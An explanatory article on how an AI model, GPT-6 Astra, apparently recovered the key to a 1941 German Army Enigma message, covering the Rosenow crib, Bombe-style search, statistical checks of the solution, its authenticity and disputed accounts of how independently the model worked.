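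Messages 172 and 173 came from the same network, and Weierud found their texts almost identical, which surprised him more than the different wheel order did. The 12 extra letters in message 173 come from a repeated signature and from the word "Bitte" (please), which the sender of message 172 had enciphered as "Btte".

The key to message 173 had been available since 2017, so other codebreakers could have tried the same idea for nine years. Sullivan and Weierud did not usually work this way. In 2005 they reported that they had broken one message of August 1941 using a guessed signature and had not guessed since, because their statistical search had become good enough without it. GPT-6 Astra tried many other approaches before settling on a place name that occurs twice in a row in message 173.

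## Guessing a place name and searching for the key

Message 173 contains the place name Rosenow twice in a row. GPT-6 Astra guessed that message 172 did too, which gave the model the 14 letters ROSENOWROSENOW to look for. Codebreakers call a piece of guessed text a crib.

The hill-climbing programs rate a trial key by how much its output resembles German, and in a short message a wrong key can score as well as the right one. A crib lets a program reject keys without rating their output. If the guess has an S where the cipher text has a K, the right key must turn S into K at that point, and any key that doesn't is wrong, regardless of the letter frequencies in the rest of the message.

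A crib also makes the plugboard much less of a problem. A program can assume one cable and work out others from it, instead of looking for them by trial and error. It can often discard a wrong wheel setting after a few steps.

But the guess has to be right letter for letter, and the program must either be given the guess's position in the message or try every position. If the sender wrote something slightly different, the search can try every machine setting without finding the key, and the failed search doesn't show what was wrong with the guess.

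### Where the guess can go

A 14-letter crib could start at 69 places in an 82-letter message. The Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so some of these are impossible. An invented fragment of 12 cipher letters, LBQKS EOTDH VG, shows how this works. If the fragment contains ROSENOW once, the word could start at six places before this rule is applied.

| Guess starts at letter | Cipher text | Guess | Result |
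|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LBQKSEO | ROSENOW | Possible |
| 2 | BQKSEOT | ROSENOW | Impossible: the sixth letters are both O |
| 3 | QKSEOTD | ROSENOW | Impossible: S and E both match |
| 4 | KSEOTDH | ROSENOW | Possible |
| 5 | SEOTDHV | ROSENOW | Possible |
| 6 | EOTDHVG | ROSENOW | Impossible: the second letters are both O |

Half of the positions are ruled out here, which is more than usual for such a short word. At a wrong position, each letter of the guess has about a 1 in 26 chance of matching the cipher letter above it, which would rule out that position. On average, this eliminates about a quarter of the positions for a seven-letter guess and about 42% for a 14-letter guess. For ROSENOWROSENOW in message 172, that would be about 29 of the 69 positions.

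As IT之家 reports, this rule alone let Leffen and the model quickly exclude many positions. But it probably left about 40 and didn't exclude any keys, so most of the work remained.

### How a Bombe rejects a wheel setting

Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman helped to develop a machine called the Bombe at Bletchley Park for searches of this kind. Ostwald and Weierud put the number of cases it had to check at 1,054,560, one for each combination of wheel order and wheel position. That number excludes the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements, because the Bombe handles them by logic.

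Suppose that ROSENOW starts at the fourth letter of the invented fragment. This pairs the letters as follows.

| Letter of the fragment | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | R | O | S | E | N | O | W |
| Cipher text | K | S | E | O | T | D | H |

At letter 5, O becomes S; at letter 6, S becomes E; and at letter 7, E becomes O. Codebreakers call a chain that returns to its first letter a loop, and loops are the most useful feature a crib can have.

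For any trial setting of the wheels, a program can compute how the wheels and the reflector connect the 26 contacts at each letter. The plugboard wiring is unknown, so the program assumes one cable and works out which other connections that cable implies. The wheel wiring in this example is also invented.

1. Choose a wheel order and a wheel position.
2. Assume that a cable joins O to A.
3. At letter 5 the operator typed O, so the current entered the wheels at A. At this setting the wheels send it back at L. The lamp that lit up was S, so a cable must join L to S.
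4. At letter 6 the operator typed S, so the current entered at L. The right-hand wheel has moved on one place, and the current now comes back at G. The lamp was E, so a cable must join G to E.
5. At letter 7 the operator typed E, so the current entered at G. It comes back at T, and the lamp was O, so a cable must join T to O.
6. But O already has a cable to A, and no letter can have two. The assumption in step 2 is wrong.

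The program then assumes a cable from O to B, from O to C, and so on, including the possibility that O has no cable. It tests each assumption with a short chain of reasoning. If all 26 fail, none of the 150 trillion possible plugboards can make this wheel setting fit the guess, and the program moves on to the next setting.

In practice it takes fewer than 26, because the contradiction also rules out the cable from O to T. At each letter, the wheels connect every contact to a different one, so two currents that start in different places can't finish in the same place. A current that starts at A finishes at T, so one that starts at T must finish somewhere else, which contradicts a cable from O to T. Turing's machine followed all such consequences at once, because an electric current spreads along every path open to it. Welchman added a panel of wires called the diagonal board, which used the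 fact that a cable from O to A is also a cable from A to O.

The same argument is short in algebra. Write P for the plugboard, as before, and Mᵢ for the combined effect of the wheels and reflector at letter i. If the machine turns the letter p into c at that point, then

P(c) = Mᵢ(P(p)).

Let x be the letter to which the plugboard connects O, or O itself if it has no cable. Going once round the loop gives the condition

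x = M₇M₆M₅(x).

At a wrong wheel setting, the right-hand side rearranges the alphabet more or less at random. A random rearrangement leaves one letter in place on average, so one loop typically rules out all but about one of the 26 assumptions, which isn't enough to reject most wrong settings. Each additional loop through the same letter divides the number of remaining assumptions by about 26. With four loops, only about 60 of the 1,054,560 cases would remain by chance, and the diagonal board removes more.

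Repeated words tend to produce loops because they reuse the same few letters. ROSENOWROSENOW has 14 letters but only six different ones, and O occurs four times. A 14-letter phrase with no repeated letters would normally be a much weaker crib.

A wheel setting that survives is only a candidate, because a 14-letter crib is too short to identify the key. There are about 4 × 10²¹ keys, and a wrong key turns the crib into the right 14 cipher letters about once in 25¹⁴ tries, so about 110 wrong keys should fit the crib at any one position. The program still has to fill in the missing cables and decipher the rest of the message to see whether it makes sense.

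### The test on FHPQX

Ostwald and Weierud used the 18-letter crib SIEGFRIEDSIEGFRIED when their simulated Bombe found all ten cables of FHPQX within seconds.

After the addressee, the message gives the sender, the SS-Totenkopf division, as "Siegfried Siegfried Toni Div". Siegfried and Toni were the German spelling-alphabet words for S and T. The crib starts at the 21st letter, well after the left-hand wheel's early step.

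This was a test of the method, since Ostwald and Weierud already knew the words were there. Someone without the text would have had to guess them, but a division's name near the start of its own message is the kind of thing a codebreaker would try. Ostwald and Weierud conclude that Bletchley Park could easily have broken these messages. They suggest it may have had too little of the traffic, or no Bombes to spare for it. The Army's radio sets on the eastern front were weak and far from Britain, so British stations had trouble hearing them.

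### What GPT-6 Astra tried first

The case study, *MVUEH*, explains why message 172 was chosen, but Weierud's account does not. A second copy of the message survived, its header was recorded, other keys from about the same date had been recovered, and people had already read related messages. Those related messages eventually provided the crib.

Before trying the crib, the model tested the day's known keys and ran automated searches, which produced nothing useful, according to IT之家. It had identified a possible link with message 173 early on, so it seems to have had the right clue some time before it found how to use it.

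Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra ajuda a decifrar mensagem nazi perdida há 83 anos* (2026) fairly calls the step from message 173 to the crib a bet. Two messages from the same day needn't have anything in common, and there was no evidence that these two did until the search worked.

The two texts turned out to be so alike that other parts of message 173 would also have worked as cribs, though not all of them. A crib containing BITTE would have failed because every letter after the missing I would have been one place off. A crib with the correctly spelled signature would also have failed, because the deciphered text has a B where the U should be. Using the whole of message 173 as a crib for message 172 would have failed for the same reasons.

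A place name was a safer guess because the sender could have phrased the request in several ways but had little choice about the name. Senders probably gave names twice so that the receiver could still read them if one copy was garbled. The repetition also gave the codebreaker twice as many letters to work with.

### The programs and the search

GPT-6 Astra then wrote the software for the search. Weierud reports that the model developed an Enigma simulator and a Bombe in Python and C++ before it began what he calls a thorough break with the crib, and Tyson also says the software came before the search. Programmers often use Python to try out ideas quickly and C++ for calculations that have to run fast, and a search of this kind repeats one small calculation billions of times.

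The press accounts also mention a three-dimensional Enigma simulator, which is easy to confuse with the one used for the search. It is an exhibit on the case study's website, where visitors can follow the current through the wheels and replay the decipherment. According to *MVUEH*, the exhibit does not run the original search.

The published size of the search is about 4.29 billion combinations of wheel behaviour and crib placement. That is a lot to check by hand, but a program that checked a million combinations a second, for example, would finish in about 72 minutes.

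The middle wheel may step while the machine enciphers the crib. The chance of this is even over a run of 14 letters. After the wheel steps, the current takes a different path, so a program that ignores the step will find contradictions even at the right setting.

The left-hand wheel's step at the 72nd letter did much less harm to this search than to a statistical one, because a Bombe uses only the letters covered by the crib. If the German text follows the order of the published translation, the request for a reply and the signature come after Rosenow. Together they have more than 25 letters, so the crib must have ended before about letter 57, before the left-hand wheel moved.

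### Doubtful letters

Errors in the cipher text were a bigger danger. The 82 letters survive in a published transcription of the message as received and in a faint image of the sender's handwritten copy. According to *MVUEH*, the two disagree in places.

If five of the 82 letters were wrong and the errors were scattered at random, a given run of 14 letters would contain at least one error 62% of the time. A simple Bombe would then probably reject the true key, even with the right crib in the right place.

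The search therefore allowed alternative readings for doubtful letters. If a faint letter could be a U or a V, the program can test the crib against both. Each such letter doubles the number of versions, so three make eight. This is manageable when few letters are doubtful, but it also makes a wrong key more likely to fit by chance. The cipher text on the case study's website is a reconstruction, with the uncertain letters underlined in gold.

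The model also looked for better sources. In one of its logs, which Weierud quotes, it reported that it had found two volumes of radio messages in the German Federal Archives, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b, and inspected the catalogue entries. It had not found an image of the form on which the receiver wrote message 172, and the archive's online viewer had not shown it the relevant scans.

Weierud confirms that both references are correct and says they are not on his website, so the model must have found them somewhere else. He had spent several weeks on those files himself. According to the log, the received messages came from a "private collection", but Weierud isn't sure what this means. It may be Waldemar Werther's papers, whose history he and Sullivan published in 2005.

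### The key

At one position of the crib, everything fitted. The settings that GPT-6 Astra found there turned the other 68 letters into German as well. *MVUEH* gives these parts of the key:

| Part of the key | Setting |
|---|---|
| Reflector | B |
| Wheel order, left to right | II, V, III |
| Ring settings, left to right | H, M, F |
| Indicator | GTA KCI |
| Start position | RWD |

The plugboard pairs are also part of the key, and the website's simulator uses them. The indicator works as it did for the message of 5 July. With the wheels at GTA, typing KCI gives the start position, RWD.

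The table below shows how the letters in the windows change from this start position. Wheel III moves its neighbour when it steps from V to W, and wheel V when it steps from Z to A.

| Letter of the message | Windows | Wheels that have just moved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | RWD | |
| 1 | RWE | Right |
| 19 | RXW | Right and middle |
| 45 | RYW | Right and middle |
| 71 | RZW | Right and middle |
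| 72 | SAX | All three |
| 82 | SAH | Right |

At letter 71 the middle wheel reaches Z, the position from which it moves the left-hand wheel. At letter 72 it turns the left-hand wheel and takes its extra step, so it moves at two letters in a row. This agrees with Weierud's statement that the left-hand wheel steps at the 72nd letter. If the sender had started the middle wheel at V instead of W, the left-hand wheel would not have moved during the message.

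The turnover's one advantage was that it revealed the setting of the middle ring. The text can't reveal the setting of the left-hand ring, because starting that rotor at R with its ring at H gives the same decryption as starting it at S with the ring at I. Only the indicator can show which of these the sender used.

### The text

Weierud and the press have published the message mostly in pieces, and *MVUEH* gives an approximate English translation. The German phrases below come from IT之家; the place name also appears in Weierud's account and the case study.

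| German | English |
|---|---|
| BTTE (for "Bitte") | Please |
| Angabe des Marschweges | specify the route of march |
| Rosenow Rosenow | I am in Rosenow, Rosenow |
| Sofort Funkantwort | Immediate reply by radio |
| WASCHBBSCH | Waschbusch (the signature) |

The deciphered text follows the Army's conventions for X and Q, so some of this spelling is editorial, but the sender seems to have written the signature out in full. Of the 12 extra letters in message 173, one is the missing I of "Bitte", which leaves 11 for the repeated signature. WASCHBUSCH has ten letters, and an X to separate it from the first signature would make 11. If the sender had used Q for CH, the name would have only eight letters.

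The case study gives the reading Waschbusch as tentative. It is supported by message 173, where the name appears twice.

The sender's copy is numbered NF 88/61. NF stands for *Nachschubführer*, the head of the SS-Totenkopf division's supply command, and Weierud notes that all messages with this mark are outgoing. So the question about the route probably came from the division's supply command. The sender prepared the message at 12:20, so the request for an immediate reply took more than five hours to arrive.

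### Ten hours or two days

Reports differ on how long the work took. IT之家 cites Leffen's figure of about ten hours for GPT-6 Astra in what the article calls its "Extra High" version, probably a setting that makes the model reason for longer. Pixel Magazine also reports about ten hours, but Weierud and Tyson's headline give two days.

| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leffen, as reported by IT之家 | About ten hours | The model's work on the problem, from searching archives to checking results |
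| *MVUEH* | Two days, 14–15 September 2026 | Investigating the copies, recovering the settings and checking the text |
| Weierud | Two days | What the model achieved |

The two figures are consistent, because ten hours is the time the model spent working and two days is the period in which the investigation took place. On 14 September Leffen's investigation found message 172 still listed as a failure on the Crypto Cellar website, and on 15 September Leffen wrote to Weierud with the key. Both figures include much more than the search. According to IT之家, the model also wrote the programs and ran experiments in parallel during the ten hours.

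Leffen told readers that making the website took 99 times as much effort as breaking the code. The figure is obviously a joke, but it suggests that the codebreaking took little of Leffen's own time.

Weierud estimates that a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months for the same work. He has good grounds for this estimate when it comes to the archives, since he spent weeks on the same files. In the key search, the crib made more difference than the model's speed, because a Bombe program can finish quickly for anyone who has the right crib. The model found a crib that worked and wrote the programs within two days. On 19 September Weierud was still going through its logs to see exactly how it had done this.

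## Checking that the solution is right

An Enigma solution is much easier to check than to find. Anyone with an accurate simulator can set the wheels, rings and plugboard, type in the 82 letters of message 172 and read the output within a few minutes. It is harder to rule out that the text is readable only by coincidence, or because the solver adjusted doubtful cipher letters until the output made sense.

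The crib is not evidence that the key is right, because any key the search returned would produce ROSENOWROSENOW. The evidence has to come from the other 68 letters. The search may have used some of them to find the last plugboard cables, but nobody supplied any German text for them. A wrong key would turn them into almost random letters, whereas the recovered key turns them into readable German. Leffen's case study, *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message* (2026), tests the key against these 68 letters and the message header.

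Whether a decrypt reads as German is a matter of judgement, though, because genuine messages contain so many errors. The text of CFYZR, the 72-letter message of 14 July 1941, ends in KASERNENGELZENME, which Ostwald and Weierud translate as "barracks area" (*Kasernengelände*). An experienced reader can see the intended word, but someone hoping for a solution could also see words in random letters. It therefore helps to know how much sensible text a wrong key could produce by chance.

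### How many letters are enough

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out a way to estimate this. The unicity distance of a cipher is the approximate message length above which only one key is expected to give sensible text. Ostwald and Weierud illustrate it with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. If the message is a single letter, all 26 shifts give a possible answer, so nobody can tell which is right. As the message gets longer, fewer shifts produce words, and soon only one does.

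The unicity distance is H/D. H is the size of the key in bits. The Enigma has about 4 × 10²¹ keys, or roughly 2⁷², so H is about 72 bits. D is the redundancy of the language, which measures how much each letter helps to rule out wrong keys. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of real text carries less because the letters around it make it partly predictable. D is the difference, which Ostwald and Weierud put at about 3.1 bits per letter for the Army messages of 1941. The unicity distance is therefore 72/3.1, or about 23 letters.

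Put another way, each additional letter cuts the number of wrong keys that still give sensible text by a factor of between eight and nine. For a message of n letters, the expected number is 2 to the power of 72 − 3.1n:

| Letters in the message | Wrong keys expected to give sensible text |
|---|---|
| 18 | About 75,000 |
| 20 | About 1,000 |
| 23 | One or two |
| 27 | About 0.0003 |
| 82 | About 10⁻⁵⁵ |

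The shortest known text in the collection has 18 letters and reads "Tagesmmldung funken", a garbled order to radio the daily report. Its index of coincidence is 4.6%, but the index for random texts of about that length can easily range from 2 to 8%. Even a computer that tried every key couldn't pick out the right text, because thousands of others would look just as good.

Message 128 of 8 July 1941 (TZLPT) has 27 letters, just above the unicity distance. Ostwald and Weierud's program finds the correct text, "Wo Roem Eins Berta Staffel Frage", which asks where the quartermaster's section is, but then overwrites it with wrong solutions that have higher trigram scores. This doesn't contradict the table, because a meaningless string of common German fragments can have a higher trigram score than a real question. Ostwald and Weierud suggest adding a check for words that the units often used, such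 as "Berta", "Eins" and "Frage".

The figure of 72 bits applies when the left-hand wheel stays still. In message 172 it moved, so the setting of the middle ring matters too. That makes 26 times as many keys, or about 77 bits, and raises the unicity distance to about 25 letters, which is less than a third of the message's length.

Leaving out the 14 guessed letters gives a stricter test. The remaining 68 letters provide about 211 bits of evidence, 134 more than the key's 77 bits. The expected number of wrong keys that would turn all 68 into sensible German is about 10⁻⁴⁰. The redundancy figure is an average, and some messages are less predictable than others. But even at half that redundancy, the unicity distance would be about 50 letters, well short of 68.

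### The effect of doubtful letters

These figures assume that the cipher text is fixed, but for message 172 the solver had to choose between readings where the two copies disagree. Each letter with two possible readings reduces the margin by one bit, so ten would reduce it from 134 bits to 124.

A much harsher assumption is that the solver could replace any ten of the 68 letters with whatever made the best German. There are about 2⁸⁵ ways to do that, which would still leave a margin of about 50 bits, so a wrong key would have roughly a one in 10¹⁵ chance of passing. The margin would disappear only if the solver could freely change about 17 letters, a quarter of the text. Some genuine messages have that many errors, and a solution to a short message with that many would deserve suspicion. Weierud reports only "several" errors in the published transcription of message 172.

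So we can be confident in the key even though some individual letters are uncertain. According to the case study, the key accounts for all 82 letters of the reconstructed cipher text. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone choosing between two readings of a faint letter would naturally prefer the one that gives better German. The letters that the website underlines as uncertain shouldn't count as evidence for the key.

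A sceptic can also compare the reconstruction with the transcription that was on Weierud's website before anyone had a solution. This would expose the simplest fraud, in which someone picks any key, enciphers a suitable German text and presents the result as a corrected reading of the old message. Two unrelated strings of 82 letters agree in only about three places by chance, so the false "correction" would have to change nearly every letter.

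### The header

The header provides a separate check. With the wheels set to GTA, the correct key must turn KCI into the start position that makes the message readable. According to the case study, the recovered key passes this test, turning KCI into RWD. IT之家 also reports that the header confirmed the settings. Weierud's account doesn't mention this test.

A wrong key could turn KCI into any of 15,625 combinations (25 × 25 × 25, since no letter can stand for itself). But the solver couldn't work out the setting of the left-hand ring from the body of the message, so it could try all 26 settings and keep whichever made the header work. About one wrong key in 600 would therefore pass. This check adds little to the evidence from the 68 letters, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of garbled German. It also helps to confirm the middle ring setting, for which the only evidence in the text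 is the 11 letters after the left-hand wheel moved.

A failed header check would have been only weak evidence against the solution, because recorded indicators can contain errors. Crypto Cellar Research's key list for July 1941 includes two deciphered messages with a wrong letter in the indicator. In message 197, MLN should be MZN, and in message 233 (XNRLR), PRQ should be PWQ. The list also gives a key and a start position for message 73, of 1 July, but neither the recorded indicator nor its most likely variants give a credible ring setting.

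### The match with message 173

A correct solution should also fit the sender, date and place. The best comparison is message 173, which has almost the same text and which Shovkoplyas had deciphered in 2017 with a different key. Weierud points out that the missing I in "Bitte" and a repeated signature account for its 12 extra letters.

The model searched with only the place name Rosenow, a crib taken from message 173, so the agreement on that word proves nothing. The request for the route, the demand for a reply by radio and the name Waschbusch all came out of the decipherment, and they all match a text that someone else had recovered nine years earlier. No solver could have contrived a key to produce this match from the existing cipher text, because almost any chosen text has no key that would produce it. There are about 10²³ keys, counting the middle ring, and about 10¹¹⁶ possible strings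 of 82 letters.

The wording is also typical of the traffic. XNRLR, the howitzer message of 18 July, contains a request for a "Funkantwort" too, though the word decrypts as VUNKANTWORT.

Using the similar message 173 to settle doubtful letters is a reasonable way to read a faint name, but those letters are then no longer independent evidence. The case study is right to call its reading of the signature tentative.

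### Two spelling mistakes

The deciphered text has BTTE for BITTE and WASCHBBSCH for WASCHBUSCH. Leffen argues that these mistakes support the solution, because someone who had made up the text would probably have corrected them.

This is a weak argument against a deliberate forgery. Anyone who has read a few deciphered Army messages knows that they are full of mistakes, so a competent forger would add some. One message has ZWISNENMELDCNG for *Zwischenmeldung* (intermediate report), and BOTKB spells the same place name in two ways within a few letters.

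The argument works better against the possibility that an honest solver adjusted the cipher text to make the result look good. Changing one cipher letter would have turned WASCHBBSCH into the correct name, and message 173 showed what the name should be. The mistake is still there, which suggests that the solver didn't change letters wherever the German looked wrong.

The two mistakes also have different causes. The sender must have left out the I of BITTE when enciphering, because if the receiver or a copyist had dropped its cipher letter, the rest of the message would have come out as nonsense, and it is readable.

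The B in WASCHBBSCH could have come from almost any stage between the sender's keyboard and the modern transcription. It doesn't necessarily mean that someone confused B with U, because the radio operators sent and received cipher letters. According to IT之家, both mistakes probably came from the radio operator, but we can't tell from the text alone whether the second one did. If its cipher letter is legible and identical in the sender's and receiver's copies, the mistake probably happened before transmission.

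### Weierud's validation and the released files

Weierud writes that after Leffen contacted him on 15 September 2026 and sent the details, it was "immediately clear" that the key and the text were correct. He could tell so quickly because a wrong key produces obvious nonsense.

Weierud confirmed the key and the text, but not every step that led to them. In a 22 September comment on *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier 2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, he wrote that only Leffen had all the logs. He didn't need them to check the key, because he could test it on the message.

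IT之家 reports that Leffen's website offers all the code, the search data and a working simulator for download, which users can use to verify the published calculations and reproduce the main steps of the key search. Visitors to the website can also deliberately put an error in the key. One suggested error is to move the right-hand ring from F to G while leaving the start position at RWD, which shifts that wheel's wiring by one place and ruins the text.

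Running Leffen's own code can't rule out a mistake in that code, so a second simulator is a better test. Crypto Cellar Research advises using one with the correct wheel wiring and stepping. The user can first try it on a message with a known key, such as message 101 of 5 July, where the indicator AIK SUD should give WER.

Stepping matters especially for message 172 because the middle wheel takes an extra step at the 72nd letter. A simulator that turns the wheels like a mileage counter would miss that step and print nonsense for the last 11 letters, even with the right key.

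IT之家 cautioned on 17 September that experts still had to review the solution. Weierud first put his page online that day, so the review of the key and text was already under way or finished. IT之家 also said the released files do not prove that the solution is the only possible one or that the message is historically genuine.

The warning about uniqueness is correct but matters little in practice. No program can try all 10²³ keys, so nobody can prove by exhaustive search that no other key works. Several others do work in a trivial sense, because changing the left-hand ring and the start position together leaves the text unchanged. But a margin of 134 bits makes a second, different German message unlikely enough to ignore. The remaining uncertainty is about single letters.

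### Is the message genuine?

The warning about historical identity is more important, because a correct key doesn't show when someone wrote a message. A forger today could invent a German text, encipher it on a simulator with a realistic key and copy the result onto an old form, and the message would pass every test of the key.

Weierud was dealing with a fake in the same week. Crypto Cellar Research's *Mystery Message* concerns a sheet of cipher text dated 10 March 1943 that had lain for years on a British cipher machine on display at Bletchley Park. In 2008 Weierud had analysed it as a possible naval or secret-service Enigma message. On 19 September 2026 a reader in Austria called Oliver pointed out that its heading nearly matched that of an intercept dated 2 November 1944. The cipher text also included UIOP, four neighbouring keys on a typewriter. Weierud concluded that Tony Sale, whom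 Oliver describes as the museum's first curator, had made up the message for the film *Enigma*. Nobody had ever deciphered the sheet, so there was no plaintext to show that it was fake.

The evidence that message 172 is genuine comes mainly from its paper records. The received version comes from Waldemar Werther's collection, while the sender's copy has an NF number, like the messages that turned up in the German Federal Archives in July 2026. The two copies therefore seem to have survived separately, and a forger would have had to plant both. Leffen's files alone can't establish this history, especially since GPT-6 Astra never found an image of the form on which the receiver wrote the message.

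## How much the model did by itself

The published accounts disagree about how much help GPT-6 Astra had in finding the key to message 172, though nobody disputes the key itself. Weierud writes that the model broke the message "entirely on its own". A subheading in IT之家's summary of Leffen's case study means roughly "The AI did not make the break alone".

### A single instruction

According to Weierud, Leffen only asked GPT-6 Astra to see whether it could break any of the unread messages on the website. The model then did all the codebreaking itself, from picking message 172 to running the search that found the key.

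Weierud's account is credible. He has worked on these messages for more than twenty years, so he can judge whether a step was sensible or lucky, and he had read at least some of the model's logs when he wrote his page. He also had no obvious reason to overstate what the model did, since it had deciphered a message that his own project had failed to break.

Сизов (2026), in *Astra та Opus пройшли тест Тюрінга*, gives much the same account. The article, which seems to be a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, says that Leffen simply told the model to find an unread Enigma message in the database and decipher it. It contrasts this with another Enigma message broken that month, for which the user gave a different AI model much more guidance, so the reporter seems to have considered how much help each model had. The article links to Leffen's own post on X for what GPT-6 Astra did.

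Other reports repeat much of the same information. Schneier's post, for example, is mostly a quotation from Weierud's page, introduced with the words "This is pretty amazing".

### Several agents and a supervisor

IT之家 describes GPT-6 Astra and several specialised agents as Leffen's tools. Some of the agents analysed historical material, some wrote search programs, and others compared the results with messages that people had already deciphered. Leffen set the goals and decided which approach to take next. Life.ru's *ИИ за 10 часов взломал немецкий шифр «Энигмы»* (2026), published a day later, also mentions specialised agents and reports that Leffen directed and supervised the research. The two articles share so many details that they probably rely on the same material, and they shouldn't count as independent sources.

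If this account is right, Leffen played an important part even though he wrote no code. After the first attempts failed, someone had to decide to bet on a place name, and that decision mattered more than any of the programming. IT之家 attributes the guess about Rosenow to "Leffen and his AI agents" together. Its account comes from the case study by the person who ran the work, whereas Weierud first heard from Leffen after the message had been broken.

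The table shows who did each part of the work, according to these accounts.

| Step | Who did it | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Leffen | All the accounts |
| Choosing message 172 | GPT-6 Astra | Weierud; Сизов |
| Finding the crib | GPT-6 Astra, or Leffen and the agents together | Weierud for the model; IT之家 for both |
| Writing the programs | GPT-6 Astra and its agents | All the accounts |
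| Changing course after failures | GPT-6 Astra, or Leffen | Weierud for the model; IT之家 for Leffen |
| Recognising success | GPT-6 Astra and its agents, at least at first | Leffen, as IT之家 reports |
| Asking for validation | Leffen | Weierud, who received the request |
| Publishing | Leffen, who used the model to build the website | Сизов |

The accounts therefore conflict on only two steps, finding the crib and changing course. On recognising success, IT之家 reports that the model tested keys and cross-checked results during its ten hours. Leffen must have found the result convincing too, or would not have messaged Weierud.

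### Can both accounts be true?

Both accounts depend heavily on Leffen. Weierud wasn't there, so he must have learned about the instruction from Leffen or from the logs. In his comment on Schneier's post, Weierud wrote that only Leffen had all the logs.

Leffen's published words leave unclear how much the model did by itself. The case study is titled *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, but "we" could cover any division of work between a person and a model. The joke about the website taking 99 times as much effort doesn't show what Leffen did in the codebreaking. Weierud gives the model all the credit, but a few paragraphs earlier he writes that it was clear Leffen "had found the correct key".

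The use of several agents is consistent with the single instruction, because Leffen may not have started them. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found that it could start, direct and evaluate subagents, including some that ran other models. GPT-6 Astra could therefore have directed an agent that read archive catalogues for Leffen's project.

"Deciding the next approach" could also mean very different things. OpenAI says the model continues with reasonable assumptions if the user doesn't answer a question, but waits for the user's input on important decisions. The user can also redirect it partway through a task, and it will still work on the original request. In such a session, the model might have listed three options and Leffen might have typed "try the second". Leffen could fairly call this deciding the next approach, even if Weierud reasonably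 concluded from the log that the model had thought of everything.

But the same features would have let Leffen tell the model to stop using statistics and look for a place name. We can't tell from OpenAI's product description which of these happened.

Most likely, the technical ideas came from the model and Leffen approved them or chose between them. Weierud is specific about how the model arrived at the message and the crib. Neither IT之家 nor Life.ru gives an example of an idea that came from Leffen alone. Сизов calls Leffen a cryptanalyst, but none of these accounts mentions any earlier codebreaking by Leffen, and IT之家 gives the job as product development coach.

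Weierud's evidence doesn't justify the word "entirely", because he was still going through the logs and didn't have all of them. The best evidence would be a complete list of what Leffen typed during the two days. Weierud would be essentially right if it contained only one request and a few approvals, but wrong about the most important step if Leffen had typed "Rosenow" before the model used it.

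### What the model started with

GPT-6 Astra also relied on many years of work by other people. Weierud and his colleagues had transcribed the message, put it online and recorded which keys had failed to decrypt it.

The most important earlier work the model used was Shovkoplyas's 2017 solution of message 173, which supplied the crib. Without it, the model would have had to guess a phrase from general patterns in the traffic or return to a statistical search.

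The note in the website's key list had already linked the two messages, so the model's early hypothesis that they might be related was a good inference from a published clue.

GPT-6 Astra used an existing method. Its attack had the same form as Ostwald and Weierud's test on FHPQX, with "Rosenow Rosenow" in place of "Siegfried Siegfried". It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model had read about that test. IT之家 says the work builds on the research of Weierud, Sullivan and Ostwald.

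The model started from the same pages a human codebreaker would have used, so relying on them doesn't count against its independence. It does limit how much credit the model can take. The model wrote its own programs, but they applied a known technique to a text that had been available for nine years. Its contribution was to connect the technique with the text and make the idea work on a faulty copy of the message.

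### The archive files

The log entry that Weierud quotes is a short progress report headed "Original-source access lead". It contains the two correct file references that were not on his website.

He thinks the model started from his July 2026 announcement of the finds in the German Federal Archives. The announcement gives no file numbers, but it names the archive and the SS-Totenkopf division. The archive keeps that division's papers under the reference RS 3-3, and according to the log, the model had inspected catalogue records. The simplest explanation is therefore that the model searched the catalogue for the division and found the volumes listed there.

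Weierud writes on his page that the model may have reached the archive's digitised collections or found the files elsewhere. Сизов reports similar guesses about the "private collection" also mentioned in the log. The guesses are that another researcher might have shared the material online, or that the model might have got into the German government's public archives.

According to the log entry, the model "traced the received corpus to a private collection", which means only that it had worked out where the incoming messages came from. It could have learned that from Sullivan and Weierud's published history of the Werther papers, without seeing any document that wasn't public.

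The two files probably had little effect on the break. The entry mainly records what the model had failed to get, and the crib came from a message on Weierud's website.

In the case study, the model also used a faint image of the sender's copy to help with doubtful letters. That copy has a number from the supply command's own series. Weierud's page doesn't explain where the model got the image. It may have been on his website, but if it came from one of the archive volumes, the archive research was more useful than it appears from the log entry.

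The entry ends with "No correspondence has been sent." A human researcher who couldn't open the scans would probably have written to the archive for a copy. The log extract gives no reason why the model hadn't. Perhaps it lacked access to email, or perhaps it regarded writing to strangers as a decision for Leffen, who did write to Weierud. The second explanation would fit OpenAI's description.

### Weeks or months

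Weierud estimated that a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months. He based this on a single published figure, the several weeks he spent on the archive files himself.

Weierud's research on those files added new messages to the list and provided better copies of old ones. The model found two correct references but no scans, work that someone used to German archives might do in a day.

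The programming would have taken a newcomer longer. An Enigma simulator is a common exercise, but a Bombe that allows for doubtful letters and a moving middle wheel is harder to write. A careful programmer might well spend a few weeks on it. But Ostwald and Weierud already had a software Bombe in 2017, so if someone had suggested ROSENOWROSENOW to them, they might have needed only a few days, mostly for the doubtful letters.

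It is much harder to say how long a person would have taken to think of the crib. The clue went unused for nine years, but there is no published record of how many hours people spent on message 172, and they may have given up on it once their usual programs failed.

The model's ten hours of elapsed time could represent far more than ten hours of work, because several agents worked on the task and ran experiments in parallel. Five agents running throughout would have done 50 hours of work. Neither IT之家 nor Life.ru gives the number of agents, the computing cost or the time Leffen spent supervising.

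A capable programmer who starts with no software would therefore probably need weeks, or months if they also had to learn about the Enigma. The model probably had a smaller advantage over the few people who already had the tools. These are all guesses, including Weierud's, because nobody has timed a person on the same task.

### The headlines

Tyson's headline correctly calls the message 85 years old. Its phrase "unsolved since it was shared online back in 2005" is more careful than most, since no known attempt on message 172 is older than that. But the headline misnames the model "ChatGPT-6 Astra"; ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat application. It also uses the phrase "autonomous AI", as if the argument had been settled in Weierud's favor.

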